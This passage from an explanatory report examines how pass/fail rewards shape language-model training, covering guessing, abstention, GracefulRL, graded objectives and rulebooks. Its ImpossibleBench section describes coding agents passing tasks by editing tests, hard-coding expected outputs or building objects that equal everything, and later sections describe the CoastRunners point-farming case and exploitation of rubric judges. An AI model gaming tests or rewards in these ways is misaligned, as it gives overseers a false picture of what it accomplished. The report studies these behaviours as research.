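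### When every attempt fails

A training algorithm can also fail to distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. GRPO, for example, compares the reward for each attempt at a problem with the average reward of its group.

Suppose a language model writes four programs to solve a problem, and a program earns a reward of 1 only if it passes all ten tests. The four programs pass nine, six, two and zero tests. All four earn 0, so no program's reward differs from the average, and the model learns nothing, even from the program that failed only one test.

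Now suppose the last program had passed all ten tests instead of none. It gets a positive signal, and the other three all get the same negative one. Training discourages the program that passed nine tests with the same weight as the one that passed two. *SEAL* (2026) proves that this is true of any group with pass/fail rewards and calls the method "failure-blind". The signals depend only on how many attempts succeed:

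| Successes out of four | Signal for each success | Signal for each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none to discourage |

A problem therefore contributes to learning only if the model sometimes solves it and sometimes doesn't. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of *G* attempts contains both successes and failures as

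1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*.

If each attempt has a 50% chance *p* of succeeding, a group of four has an 87.5% chance of containing both a success and a failure, and so of providing a signal. That chance falls to about 34% when *p* is 10% or 90%, and to about 4% when *p* is 1% or 99%. Larger groups are more likely to provide a signal. *DRIFT* (2026) uses groups of eight, and at least 83% of them provide one as long as *p* is between 20% and 80%.

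As in Chicago, the gains come in the middle, but in this case nobody has decided to focus effort there. The developer may spend just as much computing power on the hopeless problems and the easy ones as on those in the middle, and get little from either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, reports that the range of useful problems also shrinks as the model improves and more problems become ones it always solves.

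Losing the signal from hard problems is more serious than losing it from easy ones, which does little harm because the model can already solve them. *VeriGate* (2026) found that a model still earned no reward on many problems after going through the whole training set once. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls such problems the "dead zone". A model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of that paper's set of hard problems, even with 16 attempts at each.

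One remedy is to make the problem easier temporarily. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model the beginning of a correct solution and asks it to finish, so that some attempts succeed and others fail. The reward is still pass/fail, and the researchers test the model without this help. *What Broke & Why* recommends a reward with a range of values, or an algorithm that rejects groups with identical results. With a reward for each test passed, the program that passed nine would have stood out from the others.

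A problem may not stay in the dead zone, though. SEAL notes that training on other problems can change how the model approaches it. A model that learns to handle dates correctly in an easier program may then pass the tenth test in a harder one, which gives GRPO a success to compare with the failures.

### How close failed runs come

People who evaluate agents by success rate lose the same information. Many of the failed coding runs in AgentLens had stayed close to a working approach, but AgentLens judged closeness by comparing each run with others. *DetourBench* (2026) measures it exactly. Its tasks involve finding records and completing a workflow in fields such as banking, logistics and law, and are small enough for a program to search every possible route. The program can therefore calculate, for almost any unfinished run, the fewest further steps that would have led to success.

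Five models attempted 25 tasks three times each, and 99 of the 375 runs failed. In 95 of the failures, the agent reached the step limit, which was one and a half times the minimum the task required. Half of these runs ended within three steps of success, and 47 ended within two.

In one task, the agent had to choose a freight plan before a cutoff, which took at least 20 steps. Six runs failed:

- Two agents gave up when they were one step from success.
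- Three agents ran out of steps with one or three still to go.
- One agent committed to the wrong plan and could not undo it.

All six score zero. A developer who saw only the zeros wouldn't know whether to give the agents more steps, stop them from giving up early, or make them check a plan before committing to it.

These figures can't show how common near misses are in ordinary work, because the researchers chose many of the tasks for their ability to separate the models. The distances also count the steps left for an agent with perfect knowledge of the task. An agent two steps from success may have had several similar records to choose from and no way of knowing which one it needed, so two more steps might not have been enough. DetourBench didn't test larger allowances.

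The near misses are also not evidence that a pass/fail objective made the agents careless. An agent that cared only about success would have had good reason to take the last step. The two that gave up one step short must therefore have had some other fault, such as not realising that a step remained.

The number of steps left is also a poor guide to what an unfinished run is worth. The owner of the database values a half-finished migration at 50, because somebody can pick up the work later. A proof with one missing step may be worth nothing if nobody can supply that step.

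## Does training on pass/fail rewards make language models guess?

Training on pass/fail rewards made language models guess in direct tests, which researchers have run only on small models. A pass/fail reward gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a model can earn a reward only by attempting an answer. When researchers trained copies of one model with different rewards, the copy trained with the pass/fail reward almost stopped saying "I don't know". Rewarding a fallback, meaning a safe way of not succeeding such as saying "I don't know", makes the fallback worthwhile when success is unlikely. Under common training methods, though, the model may then learn to give up every time.

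### Why a guess is never worse

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. A student who doesn't know an answer often writes something plausible, because a blank earns nothing. Researchers call a model's plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

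Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If the model's best guess has a chance *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* on average, so it is better than saying "I don't know" whenever *p* is above zero, even if *p* is only 1 in 365. Guessing is still better when the model can search the web but finds nothing useful.

The same arithmetic affects which models look best. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one model says "I don't know" to the remaining 40, it scores 60 with no errors. If the other guesses, it averages 64 correct answers and 36 wrong ones, and ranks higher on a leaderboard. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks used pass/fail grading with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth grades answers from 1 to 10, but under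 its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

But hallucinations begin before training on pass/fail rewards, when a language model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this imitation alone produces errors, even if every sentence in the text is true. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could reduce or reinforce this tendency, and their argument implies that a pass/fail reward will do little to reduce it.

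### One model, two rewards

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied guessing by training the same model under two different rewards. The pass/fail reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The three-valued reward was +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. None of the studies of agents that do damage while succeeding compared two rewards on the same model.

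The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The model could consult retrieved documents, some of which were unhelpful or wrong.

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Pass/fail reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Pass/fail training made the model more accurate and slightly lowered the share of wrong answers. The three-valued reward halved that share, but accuracy was 3.7 points lower than with the pass/fail reward.

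Guessing did more harm when the models had no documents to consult. Across four sets of questions, pass/fail training raised the right answers of another small model, Qwen2.5 7B, from 22.7% to 28.6%, and its wrong answers from 61.4% to 70.6%. The three-valued reward cut wrong answers to 12.9%, but right answers fell to 18.6%. Someone who wants as many right answers as possible would still choose the pass/fail version.

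The difference comes from the training signals that GRPO computes. Suppose a group of four answers has one right answer, two wrong answers and one "I don't know". Under the pass/fail reward, "I don't know" gets the same negative signal as the wrong answers. An attempted answer sometimes gets a positive signal but "I don't know" never does, so the model gradually stops saying it. Under the three-valued reward, the right answer gets +1.51, each wrong answer −0.90 and "I don't know" +0.30. With this reward, the signal for "I don't know" is positive whenever a group has more wrong answers than right ones, and negative when it has more right than wrong.

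Wei and colleagues also found that pass/fail training removed an ability the model already had. Before training, sampling many answers to a question and taking the most common one led to fewer errors and more "I don't know" answers. After pass/fail training, the model hardly ever said "I don't know", however many answers they sampled.

Training without rewards can have this effect too. When Wei and colleagues trained the models only to imitate correct answers, the models also answered every question. When given no documents, the Llama model trained this way was wrong 75.2% of the time on average, compared with 63.3% after training on the pass/fail reward. Any training that never shows a model a good "I don't know" may teach it to guess.

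### Guessing late in a game

In a task with several steps, a model may become more willing to guess as its chances run out. For *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), Arora, Liu and colleagues trained a small language model to play Minesweeper, a puzzle on a grid of covered squares. Uncovering a mine ends the game, and uncovering a safe square shows how many of its neighbours hold mines. The player wins by uncovering every safe square within a limited number of turns.

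A model rewarded only for winning hit mines much more often in the second half of its 12-turn games. By then, a safe move that couldn't lead to a win had no value under that reward, while a risky move still had some chance of leading to a win.

A second model, which also earned half a point for surviving without finishing, had a much lower error rate late in the game, including on the final turn. This suggests that the reward accounts for much of the late recklessness, although late moves might also be riskier because the easy squares have gone. The comparison isn't perfect, since a model that plays differently reaches different boards.

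### Tests that no honest program can pass

A coding agent can face a similar choice between admitting failure and faking success. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. A test might require the answer 3 where the instructions imply 2, or two tests might require different outputs for the same input. They told the agents to follow the instructions, to stop and report any faulty test, and not to modify the tests. An agent could therefore pass only by cheating.

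GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those in which the tests contradicted each other. Agents passed by editing the tests, or by writing code that checked for the tested input and returned the value the test required. Some created an object that counted as equal to everything. Others counted how many times the test had called their program, so that it could give a different answer each time.

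The rate of cheating depended heavily on the problem, the instruction and whether the model could see the tests. On shorter, self-contained problems with one wrong value, GPT-5 cheated 2.9% of the time. On short problems with contradictory tests, it cheated 92% of the time under a looser instruction and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop if it found a faulty test. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the ordinary versions of the tasks.

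Agents also cheated less when they could stop without passing the tests. In the standard setup, an agent that failed the tests got feedback and had to keep going. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by flagging the task for a human, cheating on contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. It fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

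Because these experiments used models that were already trained, they can't show that pass/fail training caused the cheating. An agent that aimed only to pass the tests would have ignored the option to call a human, since calling one never passes them. GPT-5 often used this option, which suggests that it had learned something besides how to pass, and that the standard setup gave it little chance to act on what it had learned.

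### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original set of 6,000 questions. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model did not get right, this is the share it answered wrongly, rather than answering partially or declining to answer.

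Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate in November 2026 at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The rate was only 4% for two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Leading models can therefore be very good at declining to answer, though the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from their training rewards.

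OpenAI's models guess less than they used to. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate then rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but this may not be a real increase, because Artificial Analysis removed some easy questions from the test in October.

A high hallucination rate doesn't always mean that a model answers blindly. Suppose a model answers every question, is 80% sure of each answer, and is right 80% of the time. Its hallucination rate will be 100%, because it never declines a question that it would get wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 is a milder example. At maximum effort it answers 79% of the questions correctly and has the highest net score, 67, where each wrong answer cancels a right one. It therefore answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 57%. Some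 of those wrong answers may have been reasonable bets.

A model's hallucination rate can also vary greatly with how it is measured. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis's rate for the same model is 51%, so it and OpenAI must have measured different things.

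### Adding a third outcome

Rewarding a fallback more than an error gives a model a reason not to guess. Suppose a success gets a reward of 1, a fallback gets *c* and an error gets 0, with *c* between 0 and 1. An attempt with a chance *p* of success gets an average reward of *p*, so the model should make the attempt only if *p* is greater than *c*. If *c* is 0.8, a model that is 70% sure should fall back, because answering would get only 0.7 on average.

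A penalty for errors has the same effect. If a success scores 1, a fallback 0 and an error −*L*, an attempt scores *p* − (1 − *p*)·*L* on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Penalty for an error (*L*) | Attempt only above | Average score at 70% sure | Average score at 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.20 | 0.80 |
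| 9 | 90% | −2.00 | 0.50 |

For the owner of the database, a clean success is 50 better than a safe stop and a destroyed database is 550 worse, so *L* is 11 and the agent should gamble only if its chance of success is above 11/12, or about 92%. The reckless plan has only a 65% chance. The careful plan has a 60% chance, but the threshold doesn't apply to it because it always fails with a safe stop, which makes it worth trying at any chance of success above zero.

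Kalai and colleagues would state the confidence threshold in each question. The instructions would be to answer only if more than, say, 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points. If the threshold is hidden, different models do best under different penalties, depending on how readily they answer. If it is stated, a single model can do best under all of them by adjusting how often it answers. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks such as SWE-bench to adopt this scoring, because a separate hallucination test would do little while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

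Developers can also adjust the reward for "I don't know" during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) found that a moderate reward greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

A reward with just two values can count "I don't know" as a pass, much as the database owner could count a safe stop as a pass. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tested such a reward on the small model Qwen3-8B. After training, the model declined 55.2% of the questions in the PopQA set, mostly ones it would otherwise have got wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. But this reward makes *c* equal to 1, so a model that declined every question would get full marks. Qwen3-8B must have kept answering some questions because of something other than this reward, such as habits from earlier training.

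### Why models learn to give up

Arora and colleagues found that a model trained with rewards of 1, *c* and 0 often learns to use the fallback for every task, although in principle it should learn to attempt the tasks it can do and use the fallback only for the rest.

Arora and colleagues showed this with a small neural network that had to find its way through mazes. It could head for the goal, which it had to reach within 50 steps, or take an easy passage to a safe square. Hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. With a reward of 0.4 for the safe square, both GRPO and a related method, RLOO, soon trained the network to go there every time. When they varied the reward under RLOO, every value they tried from 0.3 upwards had the same result. At 0.1 the network stopped using the safe square, and at 0.2 it still succeeded some of the time but soon stopped improving.

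The threshold helps explain how the collapse starts. A beginner that reaches the goal 10% of the time gets more reward on average by taking 0.4 for the safe square. But the more often it goes there, the less it practises the maze, so it may never become good enough for trying the maze to be the better choice.

The model then gets stuck because of how training adjusts it. Most methods follow the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would raise the average reward fastest. Arora and colleagues proved that this gradient shrinks towards zero as a model starts to produce the same outcome every time, even if that outcome isn't the best.

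A toy model with one adjustable number for each outcome shows the effect. Raising a number makes its outcome more likely. Let *c* be 0.4, and suppose the model falls back 98% of the time, succeeds 1% of the time and makes an error 1% of the time. The gradient for the success number is 0.01 × (1 − 0.402), or about 0.006. If success and error each fall to 0.01%, the model has more to learn, but the gradient drops to about 0.00006, so each training step changes the success number by about a hundredth as much.

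Training also samples a limited number of attempts, which makes it even harder to escape the fallback. If a model tries to solve the problem only once in ten thousand attempts, almost every group will contain nothing but fallbacks, leaving GRPO nothing to compare.

Yet Wei and colleagues used an ordinary three-valued reward with GRPO, and their models didn't collapse. Their rewards of +1, 0 and −1 are equivalent to setting *c* at 0.5, which is higher than the value at which the maze network collapsed. A likely reason is that their models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so from the start, answering those questions earned more reward than abstaining. Their training also penalised the models for moving far from their earlier behaviour, which may have kept them from settling on one response. This kind of reward can therefore cause collapse but doesn't always, and the risk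 is probably greatest when a model starts out weak.

### GracefulRL

Arora and colleagues' remedy, GracefulRL, keeps the same three outcomes but changes what training maximises. If *S* is the model's chance of success on a task and *E* its chance of an error, the usual objective is *S* + *c*·(1 − *S* − *E*). GracefulRL replaces this with

(1 − *c*)·log *S* + *c*·log(1 − *E*).

The logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches zero. A model that always falls back has an *S* of zero, which is infinitely bad under this objective. In the toy model above, the gradient for the success number stays at about 0.6 whether the model succeeds 1% or 0.01% of the time.

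The two objectives send different signals even in a small group of attempts. Suppose *c* is 0.5 and a group of eight contains one success, five fallbacks and two errors. The table compares a simple signal, the reward minus the group's average, with GracefulRL's, leaving out a small constant that GracefulRL adds to stabilize training.

| Outcome | Number in the group | Reward minus average | GracefulRL signal |
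|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | +0.56 | +0.46 |
| Fallback | 5 | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| Error | 2 | −0.44 | −0.13 |

Ordinary training encourages the fallbacks, although the model already uses them most of the time. GracefulRL slightly discourages them, because the group contains a success for the model to learn from. If the group had contained only fallbacks and errors, GracefulRL would have encouraged the fallbacks. The model still learns nothing from a group of only fallbacks. The proof that the gradient does not vanish applies to the average over all possible attempts, not to a small sample.

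GracefulRL's logarithms also change the best behaviour. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with a fixed chance *q*, and the model can choose only how often to try. If *q* is at least *c*, it should always try, as under the ordinary reward. If *q* is lower, the ordinary reward is highest when the model never tries, while GracefulRL's objective is highest when it tries a fraction (1 − *c*)/(1 − *q*) of the time. With *c* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.1, that is about 22%. The model keeps practising hard problems, but it also keeps making some errors that it would avoid under the ordinary reward.

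Arora and colleagues trained two small language models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on maths problems. Each problem came with an instruction about how careful to be, which depended on the value of *c*. At *c* = 0, the instruction was to be optimistic and always attempt an answer. At *c* = 0.8, it was to be careful and avoid guessing. On problems from AIME, a hard American maths competition, the larger model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time at *c* = 0 and 8.9% of the time at *c* = 0.8, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

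The same model was tested under two instructions, and the 79.1% comes from the one that told it to guess. If it obeyed and answered every problem, its success rate fell from 20.9% under that instruction to 17.8% under the other, while the share of its answers that were right rose from about a fifth to two-thirds. That is a big improvement, but two-thirds is still below the 80% chance of being right at which answering becomes worthwhile when *c* is 0.8.

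The caution carried over somewhat to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that often have no good answer, the model scored 0.677 for declining the right questions when given the careful instruction. It scored 0.472 when *c* was 0.2, and a version its developers had trained to follow instructions scored 0.590.

In Minesweeper, avoiding a mine without finishing the puzzle counted as the fallback. Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles that took 8 turns to solve, then tested it on 500 new puzzles with a limit of 12 turns.

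| Training | *c* | Success | Error | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With *c* at 0.5, the model won more games and hit fewer mines. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to stay safe led it to positions from which winning was easier. This makes sense for Minesweeper, where hitting a single mine ends the game. On a maths problem, by contrast, a model that says "I don't know" gives up its chance of success. The gain didn't appear when *c* was 0.25, so the size of the fallback reward matters even under GracefulRL.

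None of these experiments involved a large model, a coding agent or a long task with many actions, the settings where a bad gamble could do the most damage. The experiments also had clear fallbacks. For a coding agent, restoring the original files might be safe on one project but destroy a colleague's work on another, so somebody has to decide in advance what counts as a safe failure.

### Rewarding honest confidence

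A model can also learn to answer every question and give a confidence *q*, between 0 and 1, that its answer is right. Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed this method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one.

The model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, its average reward is 0.49 when it states 70%, 0.45 when it states 50% and 0.40 when it states 100%. A model that states its true chance *p* gets *p*² on average, so training still rewards it for finding the best answer it can. It also loses little by attempting a hard question, as long as it gives its answer a low probability of being right.

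The user can then set any confidence threshold after training and see only the answers that meet it. The same model could serve a doctor who wants 95% confidence and a quiz player who accepts 50%. With GracefulRL, the model instead learns a few levels of caution during training and doesn't give its confidence as a number.

Arora and colleagues compared the methods on exam problems, using both sizes of model. They varied the confidence threshold for RLCR and the instruction for GracefulRL. GracefulRL had more successes and fewer errors across the range. They developed GracefulRL themselves, so a comparison by another group would be useful.

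RLCR is harder to apply to tasks with several steps. A confidence estimate for one final answer doesn't help a Minesweeper player decide whether to uncover another square, or an agent halfway through a migration decide whether to continue, stop or undo its work. The agent has to learn how to carry out the fallback as well as when to use it.

Neither method accounts for how much harm an error does. A wrong birthday and a wrong drug dose earn the same reward under GracefulRL, and also under RLCR if the model is equally confident in both. Kalai and colleagues accept the same limitation in their scoring proposal, which sorts answers only into right, wrong and "I don't know".

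## What do graded objectives repair, and what new problems do they bring?

A graded objective gives outcomes more than two values, so an agent that pursues one can prefer a near miss to a disaster. With suitable grades, the agent has less reason to take reckless gambles and more reason to value partial progress. Side effects still don't affect its score unless the grades cover them. Grading also brings new problems, because somebody has to decide how much worse one failure is than another, and the agent may collect partial credit instead of finishing the task.

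### Raising the shortfall to a power

A simple way to grade failures is by shortfall, the distance between an outcome and the success threshold. In 1984, the economists James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke published a family of poverty measures that does this with one adjustable number. They recall in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures* that the idea came from a study of food poverty in Kenya. The survey data showed how far each household fell short of an adequate diet, and a headcount would have discarded that information.

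If the poverty line is *z* and a poor person's income is *y*, that person's score is

((*z* − *y*)/*z*)^*a*.

Everyone at or above the line scores 0, and the measure is the average over the whole population. When the power *a* is 0, every poor person scores 1, so the average is the headcount. When *a* is 1, the measure counts the total shortfall. When *a* is 2, a shortfall twice as large counts four times as much. As *a* grows without limit, only the poorest person's condition matters.

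Any power above 1 meets both of the conditions that Sen proposed and the headcount violates.

The same formula can score a risky plan, with probabilities in place of shares of the population, and lower scores are better. Suppose the threshold is 100, and an agent can have 80 for certain or take a gamble with an 85% chance of 100 and a 15% chance of 0.

| Power | Sure 80 | Gamble | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
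| 0 (pass/fail) | 1 | 0.15 | gamble |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | gamble |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.15 | sure 80 |

At power 1 the agent still gambles, because the gamble falls short by 15 on average and the sure result falls short by 20. The agent prefers the sure result once the power exceeds about 1.18.

A designer could choose the power by deciding how many outcomes of 80 should be as bad as one outcome of 0. That number is 1 at power 0, 5 at power 1, 25 at power 2 and 125 at power 3. A high power can make the agent too cautious. At power 3, it prefers a sure 80 to a gamble with a 99% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of 0, though many owners would take the gamble.

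Suppose we score the database migration by its shortfall, the share of the data that the agent fails to move. Stopping safely halfway gives a shortfall of 0.5, destroying the database gives 1, and both kinds of success give 0. Raising the shortfall to a power can't distinguish one success from another, because 0 raised to any positive power is still 0.

| Power | Destructive plan | Careful plan | Reckless plan |
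|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Grading moves the careful plan ahead of the reckless one, but the destructive plan stays first at every power, because deleting the backups doesn't add to the shortfall. The scale also gives a destroyed database and an untouched one the same lowest score, since the agent has moved nothing in either case.

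### An investor who counts every missing dollar

Investment researchers call these scores lower partial moments. Krabichler and Wunsch (2023) show in *Hedging goals* that, in the standard model of a market, an investor who minimises the average shortfall follows exactly the same strategy as one who maximises the chance of reaching the goal, though one might expect the first to be more careful. Minimising the average of the shortfall raised to any power from 0 to 1 leads to Browne's all-or-nothing strategy.

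When the shortfall is raised to the power 1, each dollar up to the goal reduces it by the same amount, so the investor still does best to reach the full goal in the cheapest futures and put nothing in the others. At higher powers, a dollar helps more in a future that has no money than in one where the goal is nearly met, so the investor spreads the money out. Basak and Shapiro's limit on expected loss worked better than the power 1 objective because it constrained an investor who already disliked risk, whereas at power 1 the expected shortfall is the whole objective.

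In Krabichler and Wunsch's main example, an investor has $70 and wants $100 in ten years. The stock earns 8% a year with a volatility of 30%, and the bank pays 1%. The table gives the results for an investor who can trade continuously. The middle row comes from their formula with the power set to 2.

| Power | Chance of reaching $100 | Average final wealth | Final wealth in a 1-in-20 bad case |
|---|---|---|---|
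| 0 to 1 | 93% | $93 | $0 |
| 2 | 0% | $87 | $66 |
| 5 | 0% | $80 | $74 |

Grading removes the risk of ruin, but the investor never reaches the $100 goal. If the penalty is the shortfall raised to the power 2, a shortfall of one dollar counts a hundredth as much as a shortfall of ten, so the last few cents are never worth the risk. The investor typically finishes with about $90. As the power grows without limit, the investor keeps everything in the bank and ends up with $77. Grading therefore suits a pension, where $90 is nearly as good as $100, but not somebody who needs the full sum to pay for an operation.

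The pass/fail goal has its own weakness when trading is imperfect. In simulations with trades once a week, the all-or-nothing strategy reached $100 only 47% of the time, although average final wealth was still $93. With a trading cost of 0.5%, the success rate fell to 1% but the average only fell to $88, so most of the failures must have been near misses.

### Grading a logical specification

Engineers often use temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on behaviour over time, to specify what a machine must do. It includes the operators "always" and "eventually", which correspond to maintenance and achievement tasks. In the ordinary version, a run either satisfies a formula or violates it.

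Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, replace this verdict with a robustness degree, which measures how far the system's recorded behaviour is from the border between satisfying and violating the formula. It is positive for a success and negative for a failure. If a room must always stay between 65 and 75 degrees, a day with temperatures from 67 to 74 scores +1, because a change of slightly more than one degree could break the rule. A day that peaks at 78 scores −3.

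Unlike the shortfall family, this method grades successes as well as failures. A controller that aims for a high score will leave a margin for faulty sensors and gusts of cold air. But the margin covers only the conditions in the formula, so it protects the backups only if the formula includes them.

The exact distance is usually too hard to compute, so Fainekos and Pappas use a cautious estimate. They measure the distance for each basic condition, then take the smallest value for "and" or "always" and the largest for "or" or "eventually". Suppose a signal stays at 0 and must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. It could move by almost 2 in either direction without breaking the rule, but the estimate is only 1, because 0 is 1 away from the nearest edge of each range.

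Using the smallest value as the score still treats some different failures as equal. Once the room has reached 78 degrees, the day scores −3 whether the heat lasts a minute or until midnight, so a controller that optimizes only the score has no reason to cool the room. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) proposes averaging over every moment and every part of the formula, which rewards a system for satisfying its requirements more of the time. It also puts the parts on a common scale, so that the relative weight of a requirement in degrees and one in metres doesn't depend on the choice of units.

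Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, wanted grades that need no numbers from the designer. Their logic gives "always *p*" five values, from best to worst:

- *p* never fails.
- *p* fails only a finite number of times.
- *p* holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often.
- *p* holds only a finite number of times.
- *p* never holds.

Some promises depend on the surroundings, such as "if the doors always stay shut, the room will always stay warm". In ordinary logic, opening a door once makes this statement true, so the heater may then do anything. A robust version of the logic keeps a small breach by the surroundings from excusing a large one by the machine. If the doors open only a finite number of times, the room may get cold only a finite number of times.

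The grades need no numbers, but they are coarse as a result. One lapse gets the same grade as a thousand, provided the lapses stop. "Eventually *p*" still has only two values, so an agent that misses an achievement goal gets no credit for coming close. Tabuada and Neider sketch a companion logic that grades successes, for example by preferring a goal that stays achieved to one achieved only briefly. They leave open how to combine the two logics.

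### Ranked rules for self-driving cars

A self-driving car has many goals and sometimes can't meet them all. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method that their company, nuTonomy, used for its cars. Each rule scores how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance, and a rulebook orders the rules by priority.

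Their first example is a speed limit of 45 km/h. Under a rule that scores 0 for staying below the limit and 1 for exceeding it, a car that has to speed for a moment has no reason to slow down again. They recommend scoring the time spent above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the greatest excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision will still brake. They also refuse to label any outcome impossible or forbidden. When every option is terrible, the car must "keep calm and choose the least catastrophic option".

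The ranking settles conflicts between rules. Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane and the car can't stop in time. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying in lane, the car crosses the double line. If a vehicle is coming in the other lane, a rulebook can rank avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those that wouldn't. The car then stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

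Ranking the rules means the designer doesn't have to decide how many seconds of speeding are as bad as a given impact. But under a strict ranking, the smallest improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one, just as a tenth of a percentage point of success probability could outweigh all the company's backups. Rules of equal rank can be traded off against each other, but then someone has to decide how much a violation of one counts against a violation of another.

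Strict rankings are harder to use under uncertainty, because the rulebook ranks outcomes and a plan can lead to any of several outcomes with different probabilities. Suppose an agent ranks avoiding data loss above finishing the migration, and compares plans by their average violation of each rule. If every way of doing the migration has even a one-in-a-million risk of losing data, the agent will do nothing.

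Censi and colleagues think the priorities should ideally come from national regulations based on public debate. Some of the less critical numbers, such as how much room to leave when passing an obstacle, could come from data on local driving. Although choosing a scale is partly a technical question, ranking one person's injury against another's is not.

### Points for progress

Partial credit gives an agent a reason to make progress, but sometimes it also rewards the agent for never finishing. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described the best-known case, an agent they had trained on the boat-racing video game *CoastRunners*. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the way. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into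 other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored about 20% more on average than human players.

With a reward of 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, the circling would have earned nothing. But a beginner could not have learned from that reward until it first finished the course, which is why designers offer points for progress.

### Rubrics for language models

A similar problem now arises when language models are trained with rubrics. A rubric is a checklist for judging answers that no automatic test can check, such as medical advice. A second language model, the judge, checks the answer against each criterion. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the criteria met, so an answer that meets half the criteria by weight earns about half the full reward.

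Some of the new problems come from the judge that grades the answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases, and random noise. Training can raise the score by improving the answer or by exploiting the biases. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes answers that satisfy a rubric's wording but not its meaning, such as text padded to look complete.

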